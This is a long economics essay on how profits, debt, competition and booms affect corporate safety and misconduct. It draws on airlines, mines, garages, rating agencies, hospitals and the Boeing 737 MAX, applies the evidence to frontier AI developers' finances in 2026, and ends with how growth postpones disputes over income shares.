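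Airlines with a profit margin 7.6 percentage points higher, a typical difference in Rose's data, had 7.4% fewer accidents. At the rates of the early 1980s, that is 3.17 accidents per million departures instead of 3.42. The estimate is only borderline significant, but it was larger and more precise when Rose compared each airline with itself in other years, so good managers who produce both profits and safety can't be the whole explanation.

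The effect seems to come mainly from the smaller airlines. Among these, an extra percentage point of margin was associated with 2 to 3% fewer accidents. Rose found no clear effect among the largest airlines, although accidents were too rare to prove that the groups differed. She suggests that large airlines could raise money more easily, or that the Federal Aviation Administration supervised them more closely. If money was the reason, a bad year should affect safety less at a rich AI developer. The comparison is less comforting if the reason was supervision, because no regulator has decades of practice at inspecting AI models.

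A later study found a different pattern. BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines profitability and their accident rates* describes research on 133 US airlines between 1990 and 2007. The airlines were safest when they were doing much better or much worse than in the recent past, and least safe when their profits were just above or just below target. Each 10% departure from an airline's profit target, in either direction, was associated with a 7% lower chance of an accident.

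*Earnings expectations and employee safety* (Caskey and Ozel, 2017) found something similar in US workplaces. It compared companies that just met or narrowly beat stock analysts' profit forecasts with companies that missed them or beat them comfortably. According to OHS Insider, about one worker in 24 was injured in the first group and one in 27 in the second, a difference of about 12%. The higher injury rate was associated with unusual cuts in spending on things like training and supervision, and with higher output per worker. The companies in the first group were close to disappointing investors, not to bankruptcy, but disappointing investors can be expensive. eBay's shares fell 22% when it missed a forecast by one cent, according to the researchers' own summary, *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2017).

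The link was weaker in heavily unionised industries, in states where employers pay more compensation for injuries, and among companies with many government contracts, which they can lose over a poor safety record. Higher liability and demanding customers therefore seem to offset some of the pressure. Investors' attention may help too. *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?* finds that companies followed by more analysts have lower injury rates, and that their managers are more likely to discuss safety on calls with investors.

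*Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety* (Cohn and Wardlaw, 2016) examines how company debt relates to workplace injuries, using US government injury records from 2002 to 2009. It compares each workplace with itself over time and allows for trends in its industry and state. When a company's debt rose by a typical amount relative to its assets, its injury rate the next year was higher by 5.6% of the average. Injuries that kept people off work rose by 6.5%. Past debt predicted injuries but future debt didn't, which makes it less likely that injuries were causing the borrowing.

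They then studied three events that gave some companies more or less cash for reasons unrelated to safety: a 2004 tax holiday on foreign profits, the financial crisis and large swings in the oil price. A typical increase in cash flow lowered injuries by about 8 to 12%. None is a perfect experiment, but each affected different companies, so a single hidden cause is unlikely to explain all three results.

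Cohn and Wardlaw also found that companies with higher injury rates were worth considerably less. If injuries cost the owners that much, companies may have cut safety because they lacked the money for it rather than because others would bear the harm. When the people at risk are outsiders, both reasons would apply.

More money doesn't always make a workplace safer, however. Charles, Johnson and colleagues (2025), in *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety*, followed US metal mines over three decades, using world prices that no single mine controls. When the price of a mine's metal rose by 1%, injuries per worker rose by 0.15% and safety violations by 0.13%. A higher price raises the value of the output lost to each hour of training. But when the price rose for a different metal that the owner produced at another mine, injuries at the first mine fell. The owner had more cash, and an hour of training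 at the first mine cost no more than before.

This result counts against the growth claim, because a boom brought both more money and more injuries. AI developers face a similar choice. Computers can't serve paying customers while they run safety tests, so a developer gives up the most revenue by testing when demand is highest.

### Computing contracts that assume growth

Contracts to buy computing power can strain a company as much as loans do. Suppose a company has sales of $100 million this year, expects $200 million next year, and signs contracts for $160 million of computing power. If its sales double, it has $40 million left for everything else. If they grow by only half, to $150 million, it is $10 million short of what it owes on the contracts alone. A company can therefore run out of money even while its sales are growing quickly.

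Anthropic's customers mostly pay for what they use, while many of its infrastructure costs are fixed. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*, the company says in its prospectus that slower growth than it expects could strain its cash and make a default on its financing agreements more likely. Two business customers provide about a fifth of its revenue, according to The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects*.

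Anthropic's growth slowed to 47% in the third quarter of 2026, according to Israel National News' *From record IPO to market surge*. The company's earlier figures imply growth of about 140% in the previous quarter. Anthropic also went from an operating profit to an operating loss of $567 million. Fortune reported that the company mainly blamed expensive short-term computing contracts.

The long-term contracts are much larger. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reports that Anthropic has agreed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036 and up to $120.5 billion with SpaceXAI, part of Elon Musk's SpaceX, by some time in 2029. The SpaceXAI contracts will cost about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is delivered, more than half of Anthropic's monthly revenue in the third quarter.

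Other totals differ from Mowshowitz's $800 billion because they include different things. The Wall Street Journal counted around $450 billion in cloud computing agreements over seven to ten years, most of which Anthropic can't cancel. After a filing in early November, Fortune put all future spending commitments at about $895 billion. Spread evenly over ten years, that would be about $90 billion a year. Anthropic's revenue at the third-quarter pace is $68 billion a year, so it would have to grow by about a third to cover that.

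### Accounting losses and cash

Anthropic reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026, but about $72 billion of this came mainly from convertible notes, which are loans that the lenders can exchange for shares. As Anthropic became more valuable, so did the shares it might have to hand over, and accounting rules record that increase as a loss even though no cash left the company. Mowshowitz puts its cash flow over the same six months at positive $3.9 billion.

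At the end of June, Anthropic still had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments, out of the $141.1 billion it had raised since its founding. It listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November. The share sale raised about $79.4 billion, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) reports that companies including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia were to buy another $26 billion of shares privately. Anthropic's June holdings and the two share sales add up to about $237 billion, before anything it earned or spent after June.

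With that much money, Anthropic is not much like the indebted companies in Cohn and Wardlaw's study. It could pay for an ordinary accident, and it has paid for harm before. When a California judge gave preliminary approval to its $1.5 billion settlement with authors in 2025, Semafor reported that the company would pay part of it from its own funds.

The reserves don't remove the problem, because most of what Anthropic's owners stand to lose is expected growth. The offering price valued the company at around $1.5 trillion, more than six times its cash. If investors stopped expecting that much growth, the owners' stake would quickly lose value while the company's contractual commitments stayed the same. Lenders already see some danger, since Anthropic's bonds are rated BB+, one notch below investment grade.

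Even a company worth $1.5 trillion could be judgment-proof, meaning unable to pay the damages it owes, after a large enough disaster. Suppose a shortcut saves it $1 billion but could cause $15 trillion in harm. Because the owners can lose no more than the company's value, they would gain on average if the chance of disaster were below about one in 1,500, while society would gain only if it were below one in 15,000.

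OpenAI looks more strained. Its adjusted operating loss in the third quarter was $10.9 billion, according to The Next Web, slightly more than its revenue, so it spent roughly two dollars for every dollar it earned. Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026), citing The Wall Street Journal, puts its annualised revenue at about $50 billion at the end of November, hardly changed in two months. Annualised revenue is the latest month's revenue multiplied by twelve. OpenAI says it is growing rapidly, and two flat months are too few to show that its growth has ended.

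A company that spends this much more than it earns has to keep persuading investors to pay the difference. That may be getting harder, as the Nasdaq fell by more than 11% between early October and mid-November and some investors doubt that AI spending will ever earn a return. If new money became scarce, OpenAI would have to cut costs quickly, and it might cut safety research because that earns nothing in the short term. Google, by contrast, can pay for AI from its advertising profits.

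### Competition from cheap open-weight models

Developers also have to pay their bills while cheaper models catch up with their own. In November 2026, the Republican chairs of two committees in the US House of Representatives reported that American companies were adopting Chinese open-weight models because they are cheap, work well and are easy to customise. The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026) lists Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the programming tool Cursor among their examples. The chairs regard this as a security risk and have a political reason to stress it. Their examples show that large customers will use these models, but not how far American developers have had to cut their prices.

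Suppose a new model earns its developer $400 million a month more than it costs to run, until an open-weight model matches it and the price collapses. A six-month lead would earn the developer $2.4 billion, but a three-month lead would earn only $1.2 billion, which may not cover the cost of training.

Extra testing also uses up a larger share of the shorter lead. If the open-weight model will arrive on a fixed date, a month of testing takes up a third of a three-month lead but only a sixth of a six-month one. The loss is much smaller if the makers of open-weight models catch up mainly by studying what others have released, because they can't start until the new model is on sale.

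These models hadn't stopped Anthropic from growing fast by late 2026. But its computing contracts run for up to ten years, and its customers can leave much sooner.

### What Anthropic tells investors about safety

In its prospectus, Anthropic treats safety as both a cost and a protection for the business. The company warns that dangerous abilities may be discovered only after a model is on sale, and that it might then have to "withdraw, retrain, or modify deployed models at significant expense." It also says that failing to manage safety risks could hurt its brand, finances and operating results. It says it regularly has to judge whether a model is safe enough to release and can't guarantee that it will judge correctly.

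Anthropic says other companies may not adopt safety measures like its own. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* quotes its warning that a serious incident involving any company's frontier AI could damage the whole industry's reputation and bring sweeping regulation. Anthropic therefore bears some of the harm from its rivals' carelessness, and they share the benefit of its care.

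In *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) objects that Anthropic says little about the risks to everybody else, and he calls for a second prospectus written for the public. Some of this imbalance is inevitable. A prospectus is written for investors, so harm to outsiders matters in it mostly as a source of lawsuits, regulation and lost customers.

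Few other developers have made comparable statements. OpenAI had not listed its shares. SpaceX, which listed in June, used 38 pages for its risk factors, compared with Anthropic's 93. The difference in length is weak evidence of how much either company would spend on safety, partly because SpaceX's risks also include those of rockets and satellites.

On the day of the listing, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company would take as long as necessary to make sure its systems were safe. "We will not bend to either business or political pressure," he said, and he added that the new money strengthened the company's resolve. Eleven days later, he announced a delay in training its next model.

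Cohn and Wardlaw's findings support his point about the money, but Caskey and Ozel's suggest that the listing creates a new pressure, because analysts will now forecast Anthropic's profits every quarter. The founders control a majority of the votes on most matters, so disappointed shareholders can't easily replace them. Shareholders can still sell, though, and a lower share price would make it more expensive for Anthropic to raise money and pay its staff in shares.

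## What other industries show about competition and cutting corners

Frontier AI developers have competed for only a few years, too short a time to tell how competition affects the care they take. Garages that inspect cars, credit rating agencies, hospitals and aircraft makers have longer records. Competition seems to have made some of them more careful and others less.

### Garages that pass cars they should fail

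New York State requires exhaust-system tests for cars, licenses private garages to do them and sets the price. A garage can't attract drivers with a cheaper test, but it can attract them by passing their cars. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) found that drivers whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return to the same garage the next year. When a garage loses a driver, it also loses their repair work, which can be worth thousands of dollars a year.

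A study of 28 million car tests at 11,423 garages between 2007 and 2010 counted each garage's rivals within 0.2 miles, about two city blocks, and compared pass rates for cars of the same make, model, age and mileage. Each extra rival raised a garage's pass rate by about 0.09 percentage points. Because only 7% of cars fail, this means each rival led the garage to pass roughly one in every 100 cars that should have failed. Over the four years, competition led to at least 39,000 extra passes. The first rival had about three times the average effect, and additional rivals seemed to keep raising the pass rate up to the fifth or sixth.

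Several comparisons suggest that competition was the cause. Garages that test only their own organisation's vehicles, such as those of the New York City police, didn't pass more cars when other stations were close by. Competition had a strong effect on pass rates for cars built before 2001, whose onboard computers are easier for a mechanic to fool, and almost none for newer ones. It also had no effect for luxury cars, whose owners rarely switch garages. Customer loyalty, which usually gives a firm more freedom to treat its customers badly, here gave garages less reason to cheat the public. Bennett and colleagues still don't consider the result definite proof of cause and effect, because garages choose where to open.

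With each additional rival, new garages became more lenient by about four times as much as established ones did. Bennett and colleagues conclude that newcomers lead the race to the bottom. But their estimates also imply that new garages were stricter than established ones unless they had at least five rivals nearby, and only 6% of garages had that many.

### Ratings paid for by the companies being rated

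A credit rating is an agency's estimate of how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. The borrower usually pays for the rating, and investors use it for free. Moody's and Standard & Poor's dominated the business until a third agency, Fitch, expanded in the late 1990s. In a typical industry, Fitch's share of bond ratings rose from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third in 2007. Its share rose much faster in some industries than in others, and Becker and Milbourn (2011) used this difference in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*

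The two older agencies gave higher ratings where Fitch gained more market share. A typical difference in Fitch's share was associated with a rating one step higher for about one company in five, or one in nine when Becker and Milbourn compared each company with itself over time. The ratings also became worse at predicting default. Companies with poor ratings were 7.7 times as likely as those with good ratings to default within three years where Fitch's share was low, but only 2.2 times as likely where it was high.

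Becker and Milbourn think competition reduced the future profits that had given credit rating agencies a reason to protect their reputation for accuracy, as Klein and Leffler's theory predicts. Borrowers see at once whether a rating is generous, but investors may need ten years to find out whether it was accurate.

This happened while Moody's revenue was growing by 17% a year, between 1997 and 2007, so fast growth was not enough to keep the agencies careful. Becker and Milbourn note that, as in the reputation models, growth doesn't help if it raises the rewards for inflated ratings as much as the rewards for accurate ones, and that a temporary boom makes cheating more tempting. However, much of the boom was in ratings of complex products such as bundles of mortgages, which they didn't study.

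Other researchers dispute the main result. *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2015) repeats the analysis, corrects for hidden differences between industries, and finds no link between Fitch's market share and the level of ratings. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality*, a study of government debt, finds that the older agencies' ratings rose after Fitch gained share but fell after DBRS, a smaller agency, gained share. The evidence on ratings is therefore weaker than the evidence on car inspections.

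### Hospitals that competed on quality

In 2006, the English National Health Service began requiring family doctors to offer patients who needed planned treatment a choice of hospitals. By then, the government was setting fixed prices for almost every treatment, so a hospital could attract patients only by offering something better. Gaynor, Moreno-Serra and Propper (2011), in *Death by Market Power*, compared about 160 hospitals in 2003 and 2007. The reform affected hospitals with several others nearby much more than isolated ones, so the difference between the two groups' changes in death rates is an estimate of the effect of competition.

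Death rates fell more where hospitals had more competition. When a standard measure of how much a few hospitals dominate an area was 10% lower, 2.5% fewer heart-attack patients died in hospital. The average death rate was 13.2%, so this is about one fewer death per 300 patients. Patients also went home slightly sooner, and spending didn't rise. The American Economic Association's *When hospitals compete, do patients win?* (2016), citing the published version, reports that survival was 2.3 percentage points higher in the most competitive areas than in the least. Gaynor and colleagues found no such gap when they ran the same test on data from 2001 and 2003, before the reform. A separate study, *Does Hospital Competition Save Lives?* (2011), also found that heart-attack deaths fell in more competitive areas.

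People having heart attacks rarely choose their hospital, so hospitals had little to gain directly from treating them better. But competition for other patients may have improved how the whole hospital was run. *Competition in health care* (Propper, 2018) cites research showing that English hospitals with more rivals were better managed, and that better-managed hospitals had better clinical results. Competition for customers can therefore help people who aren't choosing, as long as the same improvements serve both groups.

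The benefits didn't extend to every treatment. In *Hospital competition and quality for non-emergency patients in the English NHS*, Moscelli, Gravelle and Siciliani (2020) found that the reform made hip and knee replacements worse at hospitals with more rivals. Before the reform, 5.7% of hip patients returned to hospital as emergencies within four weeks. The reform raised that share by nearly 0.6 percentage points more at a hospital with an average number of rivals than at one with none. The likely reason is that the fixed price didn't cover the cost of these operations, so each extra patient increased the hospital's losses.

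An earlier experiment with competition turned out differently. In the 1990s, hospitals competed for contracts from local health authorities, which could compare prices and waiting times but had no comparable figures on the quality of care. Propper, Burgess and Gossage, in *Competition and quality*, found that competition shortened waiting times but increased deaths from heart attacks.

### Who chooses and who gets hurt

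The government fixed prices for both hospitals and garages, so fixed prices can't explain why only the hospitals improved. When firms can't compete on price, they compete on whatever the person choosing wants and can see. The outcomes differed because patients want to recover, while drivers want their cars to pass inspection.

| Market | Who chooses the supplier | What they can easily compare | Who bears the harm | Effect of more competition |
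|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car inspections | Driver | Whether the car passes | People who breathe the air | More wrongful passes |
| Credit ratings | Borrower | How high the rating is | Investors | Less accurate ratings, though disputed |
| English hospitals, 1990s | Health authority | Price and waiting time | Patients | Shorter waits, more heart-attack deaths |
| English hospitals after 2006 | Patient and family doctor | Waiting time and some measures of quality | Patients | Fewer heart-attack deaths, worse hip and knee replacements |

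In the first two markets, the person choosing the supplier benefits from its carelessness. Giving drivers better information about garages would make matters worse, because they would find the lenient ones sooner. In the 1990s hospital market, the health authorities didn't want careless treatment but couldn't detect it, so publishing death rates might have helped.

Competition may not always corrupt a market in which customers want something harmful. Thanassoulis (2022) uses a theoretical model to argue that a market with many small firms can avoid misconduct if each firm responds to new rivals by specialising, or if the misconduct provokes a strong emotional reaction.

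### Misconduct during a boom

According to the growth claim, companies behave worse once growth slows. Research on financial fraud suggests that many misbehave before then and that the slowdown exposes them.

*Booms, Busts, and Fraud* (Povel, Singh and Winton, 2007) models companies that can falsify their accounts to attract money and investors who can pay to check them. Suppose an investor puts 100 into a company and loses 40 if it turns out to be unsound. Checking the company first costs 5, so it is worthwhile only if the chance that the company is unsound is above one in eight. When times are good and investors believe that more than seven companies in eight are sound, they stop checking, and an unsound company can lie without being caught. In a slump they start checking again and discover the lies told during the boom.

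Fraud is most tempting when conditions are good but investors still turn some companies away. Povel, Singh and Winton explain in their 2004 draft of the paper that in exceptionally good times even weak companies can raise money honestly, so they have no need to lie. Making checks cheaper doesn't remove fraud but shifts it to even better times. If a closer look costs 2 instead of 5, investors stop checking only when they believe that more than 95% of companies are sound.

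In *Corporate Fraud and Business Conditions*, Wang, Winton and Yu (2010) found that companies going public were more likely to commit fraud when investors were more optimistic about their industry, except when optimism was extremely high. Investors' monitoring and executives' short-term pay both changed with investors' optimism, which helped to explain the pattern.

The studies count only detected fraud. Regulators tend to investigate more in downturns, so they are more likely to catch a fraud committed just before a slump than one committed early in a long boom. The studies may therefore overstate how much fraud occurs late in a boom. Fraud against investors also differs from carelessness about safety, because investors lose money from fraud but may lose nothing from carelessness and so have even less reason to look for it.

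With those reservations, the results weaken the growth claim's account of timing. People may blame a slump for scandals that emerge during it, even when the misconduct began years earlier. Injuries in metal mines also rose when the price of the metal rose. But the fraud research does support one version of the claim. When an exceptional boom cools into a good one, some weak companies can no longer raise money honestly but can still raise it through fraud, because investors aren't checking carefully. If growth keeps slowing, investors become suspicious and fraud gets harder.

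AI may have been entering a more dangerous phase in late 2026, when Anthropic held a huge share sale amid doubts about the returns on AI spending.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

In December 2010, Airbus launched the A320neo, a version of its best-selling short-haul jet with engines that burned about 15% less fuel. Airlines ordered it in large numbers. Boeing had been considering an entirely new aircraft. In 2011, after American Airlines agreed to buy hundreds of Airbus jets, Boeing decided instead to put new engines on the 737, a design from the 1960s. Modifying an old aircraft was quicker and cheaper, and airlines could keep using pilots who already flew the 737.

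The 737 MAX's new engines were larger and sat further forward, which changed how the aircraft handled. Boeing added software, called MCAS, that could push the nose down automatically based on a single sensor. Faulty readings triggered the software on a flight in Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people in total.

*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX*, a 2020 report by the Democratic staff of the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, blames both commercial pressure and weak oversight for the plane's two fatal crashes. The report followed an 18-month investigation by the committee.

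According to the report, tremendous financial pressure to compete with the A320neo led Boeing to cut costs and protect the schedule. Boeing had also promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if regulators required simulator training for MAX pilots, which gave Boeing a strong reason to play down anything new. Minutes of a 2013 meeting record a concern that describing MCAS as a new function could mean more training and a harder certification. Boeing later asked the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and the FAA agreed.

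Boeing had also assumed that pilots would react to a malfunction within about four seconds. In a simulator in 2012, one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds and judged the result catastrophic, but Boeing didn't tell the FAA.

The report first criticizes the FAA for letting Boeing employees do much of the certification work on its behalf. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of respondents said they had felt undue pressure. FAA managers sometimes overruled their own technical experts after Boeing objected. After the first crash, the FAA estimated that without a fix the MAX could have up to 15 more fatal accidents over the life of the fleet, but it let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software.

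The report attributes the crashes to these failures together and doesn't estimate how much each contributed. Boeing wanted to avoid new training because of competition, and weak oversight allowed it to do so.

The case fits the growth claim's point about competition, since a rival's success set off the rush, but not its point about growth. Boeing made the crucial decisions while airlines were ordering thousands of the aircraft, and the crashes exposed those decisions before orders had slowed.

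The Boeing case also fits poorly with the models of release, which assume that a company knows how dangerous its product is. Boeing's managers kept an assumption that suited the schedule after their own test had contradicted it, but nothing in the report suggests that they weighed hundreds of deaths against a training discount and chose the discount. The grounding of the aircraft cost Boeing about $20 billion, far more than avoiding the crashes would have.

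Liability works less well when a company misjudges the danger. In Choi and colleagues' one-firm model, a firm with a liability of 10 accepts a risk of up to 9.1%, the same as society would in the earlier example. If the real risk is 15% but a team under pressure estimates it at 5%, the firm releases the product, and only a liability above 19 would prevent the release.

### How closely these cases resemble frontier AI

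The car inspections most resemble AI services whose users want the harmful result, as the people who used Grok to make sexualised images did. A developer that refuses such requests can lose users to one that doesn't, but developers can also win customers through price and quality rather than leniency. New York also had a clear standard to enforce, and it audited every station in 2010, revoking 66 licences and suspending 109, but garages still cheated.

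Credit ratings are a better guide to outside safety testing than to how developers treat their customers, where the parallel is weak. If a developer chooses and pays the firm that tests its model, that firm has the same reason to be generous as a rating agency. It may also take even longer to find out whether the testers were right. Ratings can be checked against thousands of defaults, but there is no record of past catastrophes for testing a judgement that a model is very unlikely to cause one.

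Businesses that buy AI for their own work are in a similar position to hospital patients. A bank wants its model to be accurate, so competition should improve accuracy if the bank can measure it. Competition for these customers might also make models safer for everyone, as competition for planned operations seems to have helped heart-attack patients. That depends on whether the work that improves models for businesses also makes them safer for the public, and a model that follows instructions more reliably could be more useful to a criminal.

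The 737 MAX case is the closest match to competition among frontier AI companies. In both industries, a few large rivals watch one another's launches, customers can't inspect the product's inner workings, and the maker's own staff do most of the safety checks. AI developers' tests also depend on assumptions that a company in a hurry may be slow to question, such as how much a model that passes in a laboratory will misbehave in use.

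Aviation had safeguards that AI mostly lacks. Boeing needed a certificate before it could sell the 737 MAX. Investigators recovered the flight recorders from both crashes, traced the cause to the software and published their findings. Within days of the second crash, regulators around the world had grounded the fleet. Nobody could similarly withdraw every copy of a released open-weight model.

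## How economic growth postpones disputes over shares

Companies and the public can also have a distributional conflict, which is a dispute over how income, costs and risks are divided between groups. Fast growth can postpone such a conflict, because a group can lose part of its share and still have more to spend.

Suppose an economy's income is 100 and workers get 60 of it, but the next year their share falls to 59%. Their income rises to 61.4 if the economy grows by 4%, but falls to 59.6 if it grows by 1%. Growth above about 1.7% raises their income despite their smaller share. The next table shows what happens if their share falls by one percentage point a year for ten years, from 60% to 50%.

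| Growth per year | Workers' income after ten years | Income if they had kept their 60% | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 74.0 | 88.8 | 14.8 |
| 2% | 60.9 | 73.1 | 12.2 |
| 0% | 50.0 | 60.0 | 10.0 |

The workers give up the most in the fast-growing economy, where they are least likely to notice. Growth hides losses much less when they fall on a small group. If a group's share drops from 10% to 9% in a year, the economy has to grow by about 11% that year to keep the group's total from falling.

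This suggests that growth gives people less reason to object when their share of income falls, but doesn't remove the conflict over shares. Whatever the growth rate, owners gain every percentage point of income that workers lose.

### Growth as a substitute for equality

The economist Henry Wallich, a former adviser to President Eisenhower, defended this effect of growth in Newsweek in January 1972. "Growth is a substitute for equality of income," he wrote. He argued that growth gives people hope, which makes large income differences tolerable.

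*Steady-State Economics versus Growthmania* (Daly, 1974) quotes Wallich's remark to criticise it. Herman Daly, an economist who wanted an economy of constant size, thought his profession had avoided the question of fair shares by promising that everyone would prosper and no one would have to sacrifice. In a 1971 article quoted in Grist's *Means of distribution*, he predicted that distribution would become the important issue once growth ended.

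Wallich expected growth to continue. In his contribution to Rostow, Wallich and Skolnikoff's *The American Future* (1976), he called attempts to stop it misguided and futile. But a slowdown can be enough to bring the dispute back, as the drop from 4% to 1% does in the example above.

Fred Hirsch's *Social Limits to Growth* (1976) points out that growth can't multiply what Hirsch called positional goods, such as a house with an unspoiled view or a place at the most prestigious university. If a town has 100 lakeside houses and everybody's income doubles, the residents bid up the prices and the same people end up by the lake. A group whose share falls during a boom can buy more food and clothes than before, but fewer lakeside houses. Hirsch expected people to spend more on positional goods as they grew richer, so growth would become less effective at calming disputes.

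Political influence also depends partly on a group's resources relative to those of its opponents. If a company triples its spending on lobbying while its opponents increase theirs by a tenth, the opponents have probably lost influence even though they are richer than before.

### The tunnel effect

Growth can also calm people whose own incomes haven't risen. Hirschman and Rothschild (1973), in *The Changing Tolerance for Income Inequality in the Course of Economic Development*, explain this with a traffic jam in a tunnel that has two lanes going the same way. A driver stuck in the left lane cheers up when the right lane starts to move, because he expects his own lane to go next. If his lane stays stuck while the right lane keeps moving, he begins to suspect foul play and may eventually cross into it illegally.

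Albert Hirschman, a development economist, wrote the main text, and Michael Rothschild added a mathematical appendix. Hirschman called the driver's early good mood the tunnel effect. He thought it explained why people in fast-developing countries often put up with rising inequality, and he compared their tolerance to "a credit that falls due at a certain date".

One of his examples is a 1961 survey of the favelas, the poor settlements of Rio de Janeiro. Nearly half the residents said their situation had got worse over the previous five years, and another three in ten said it was about the same. Yet most thought that the growth of industry had benefited people like themselves. When asked how, they mainly mentioned jobs that friends, acquaintances or other Brazilians had found.

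Hirschman expected this tolerance to run out simply because time passes. Suppose a woman sees her neighbours getting better jobs. She thinks there is an 80% chance that the new prosperity will reach people like her, in which case she has an even chance of a better job each year. After two years without one, she should lower the 80% to 50%, and after four years to 20%, even though nothing has changed for her or the economy. If she had expected a slower process, with a one in five chance each year, she would still be 62% confident after four years. Promises of quick gains may therefore make people lose patience sooner.

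Hirschman's account differs from the theory that revolutions follow a sudden downturn after a long rise. He agreed that a downturn makes trouble more likely but thought that trouble could come without one. Governments might get no warning, because the calm early years make them complacent. If he was right, the claim that growth postpones disputes over shares is wrong about timing, since a dispute can break out while the economy is still growing fast.

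People will wait longer for their own gains if they can imagine themselves in the winners' place, which is harder when the winners are another ethnic group, another region or foreign investors. They are also more patient if they put success down to luck rather than favouritism. Hirschman thought this gave market economies an advantage, because nobody appears to be deciding who gains. He also concluded that a united country, because it tolerates inequality for longer, may face a more violent reaction when that tolerance runs out.

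Hirschman supported the theory with surveys and observers' impressions, and left it to historians to test the conclusion about united countries. In China, rising inequality has long tested people's patience. Developing Economics' *Revisiting Hirschman's Tunnel Effect and Its Relevance for China* (2018) judged that Chinese people generally seemed satisfied despite this inequality, but that it was unclear how long their satisfaction would last.

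### Whether most people are getting ahead

In a talk on his book *The Moral Consequences of Economic Growth* (2005), the economist Benjamin Friedman argued that societies become more tolerant, fair and democratic when most people feel they are getting ahead, and less so when most feel stuck. People judge this by comparing their lives with how they lived ten or fifteen years earlier, or with how their parents lived, so a recession that lasts a year or two matters little.

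Friedman meant growth in living standards for most of the population, and total output can rise without it. He counted the American 1920s as a bad period, although they are remembered as a boom, because he judged that most citizens were stagnating or falling behind. Congress imposed the strictest immigration quotas in the country's history in that decade and abolished them in the 1960s, when incomes were rising broadly.

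Friedman's main exception is the Great Depression, when almost everyone was getting poorer but Americans became more generous and strengthened their institutions. This is a large exception for a theory based on a handful of periods in each country. Friedman also predicted that China would begin to liberalise politically within his audience's lifetimes if its rapid growth continued. China grew fast for more than another decade without doing so, though he had allowed more time than that.

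### The Treaty of Detroit

After the Second World War, American governments used growth to calm disputes over shares. *The politics of productivity* (Maier, 1977) describes how US officials tried to turn political questions into questions of output, at home and in the countries they occupied or aided. Their aim, Maier writes, was "to adjourn class conflict for a consensus on growth". He thinks this approach worked because growth stayed high for almost two decades.

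The best-known bargain of this kind was between General Motors (GM) and the United Auto Workers (UAW). In November 1945, the union went on strike for a 30% raise and demanded that GM not increase the price of its cars, according to Lawyers, Guns & Money (2018), a history and politics blog. This was a direct claim on GM's profits, since GM couldn't have passed the cost on to its customers. The union got a raise of 18.5 cents an hour, the same as other unions had already accepted.

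GM proposed a different kind of deal in 1948. Levy and Temin (2007), in *Inequality and Institutions in 20th Century America*, explain that its chief executive, Charles Wilson, expected inflation to continue and feared it would provoke strikes. GM had just begun a $3.5 billion expansion that depended on steady production. He offered a two-year contract with two automatic raises. One would follow the government's consumer price index, and the other, called the annual improvement factor, would add 2% a year so that workers benefited from rising productivity.

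In return, the union left decisions about production and investment to management. Walter Reuther, the UAW's president, at first thought the 2% was too low. He eventually accepted it because his members needed the money, and he said publicly that most of the people who ran government and industry weren't acting in the public interest.

In 1950 the two sides agreed on a similar contract for five years that included a pension and covered half the cost of health insurance. Chrysler had just been through a 104-day strike that left 100,000 people in Detroit out of work, according to MotorCities. Fortune named the GM contract the Treaty of Detroit and wrote, "GM may have paid a billion for peace but it got a bargain."

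The contract guaranteed that workers' pay would grow, but not that they would keep their share of the company's output. Suppose output per worker rises 3% a year while pay rises 2% above inflation. After five years, the workers can buy 10% more, but their share has fallen from, say, 60% to 57%. If output per worker rose only 1% a year, their share would increase, and the company would soon want to renegotiate.

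In his *Report to the Membership* (1951), Reuther told the union's million members to expect gains worth about $700 a year each by the end of the contract. He reminded them that raises between 1940 and 1950 had added more than 50 cents an hour to their pay but only six cents to its buying power. The contract would stop inflation from cancelling their raises this way, but he said workers still weren't getting their full share of what the economy produced.

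The peace was never complete. About two years later, according to TIME's *Wages & Salaries*, the union asked GM to raise the pension and the improvement factor, although the contract didn't require GM to reopen talks until 1955. Workers who had lost their say over job assignments built up a backlog of complaints about daily conditions. *Problem of Productivity*, a history of postwar bargaining, finds that unions and managers kept treating negotiations as a fight over how to divide income, despite official talk of shared growth.

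American officials promoted the same idea in Europe through the Marshall Plan, the US aid programme for rebuilding the continent. *The Politics of Productivity and the Politics of Anti-Communism* describes a drive to raise output, run partly by American trade unionists. The UAW's federation, the Congress of Industrial Organizations, supported the drive at first but lost faith because local employers were hostile to collective bargaining and senior officials wouldn't insist on it. Without bargaining, workers had no assurance of getting any of the extra output.

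### What happened when growth slowed

Between 1947 and 1973, American output per hour and the income of the median family both roughly doubled. Levy and Temin credit strong unions, high taxes on top incomes, a high minimum wage and governments willing to intervene in disputes, rather than growth alone. Even companies without unions offered terms similar to those at unionized companies.

Productivity growth slowed sharply in the 1970s, and most of these arrangements collapsed afterward. In 1980, the median full-time worker's pay and benefits equaled 60% of average output per worker. By 2005 that share had fallen to 43%. Because output per hour rose by 67% over the same period, the worker's weekly pay and benefits still rose by 19%, from $736 to $876 in 2005 dollars. If the share had stayed at 60%, they would have reached about $1,230.

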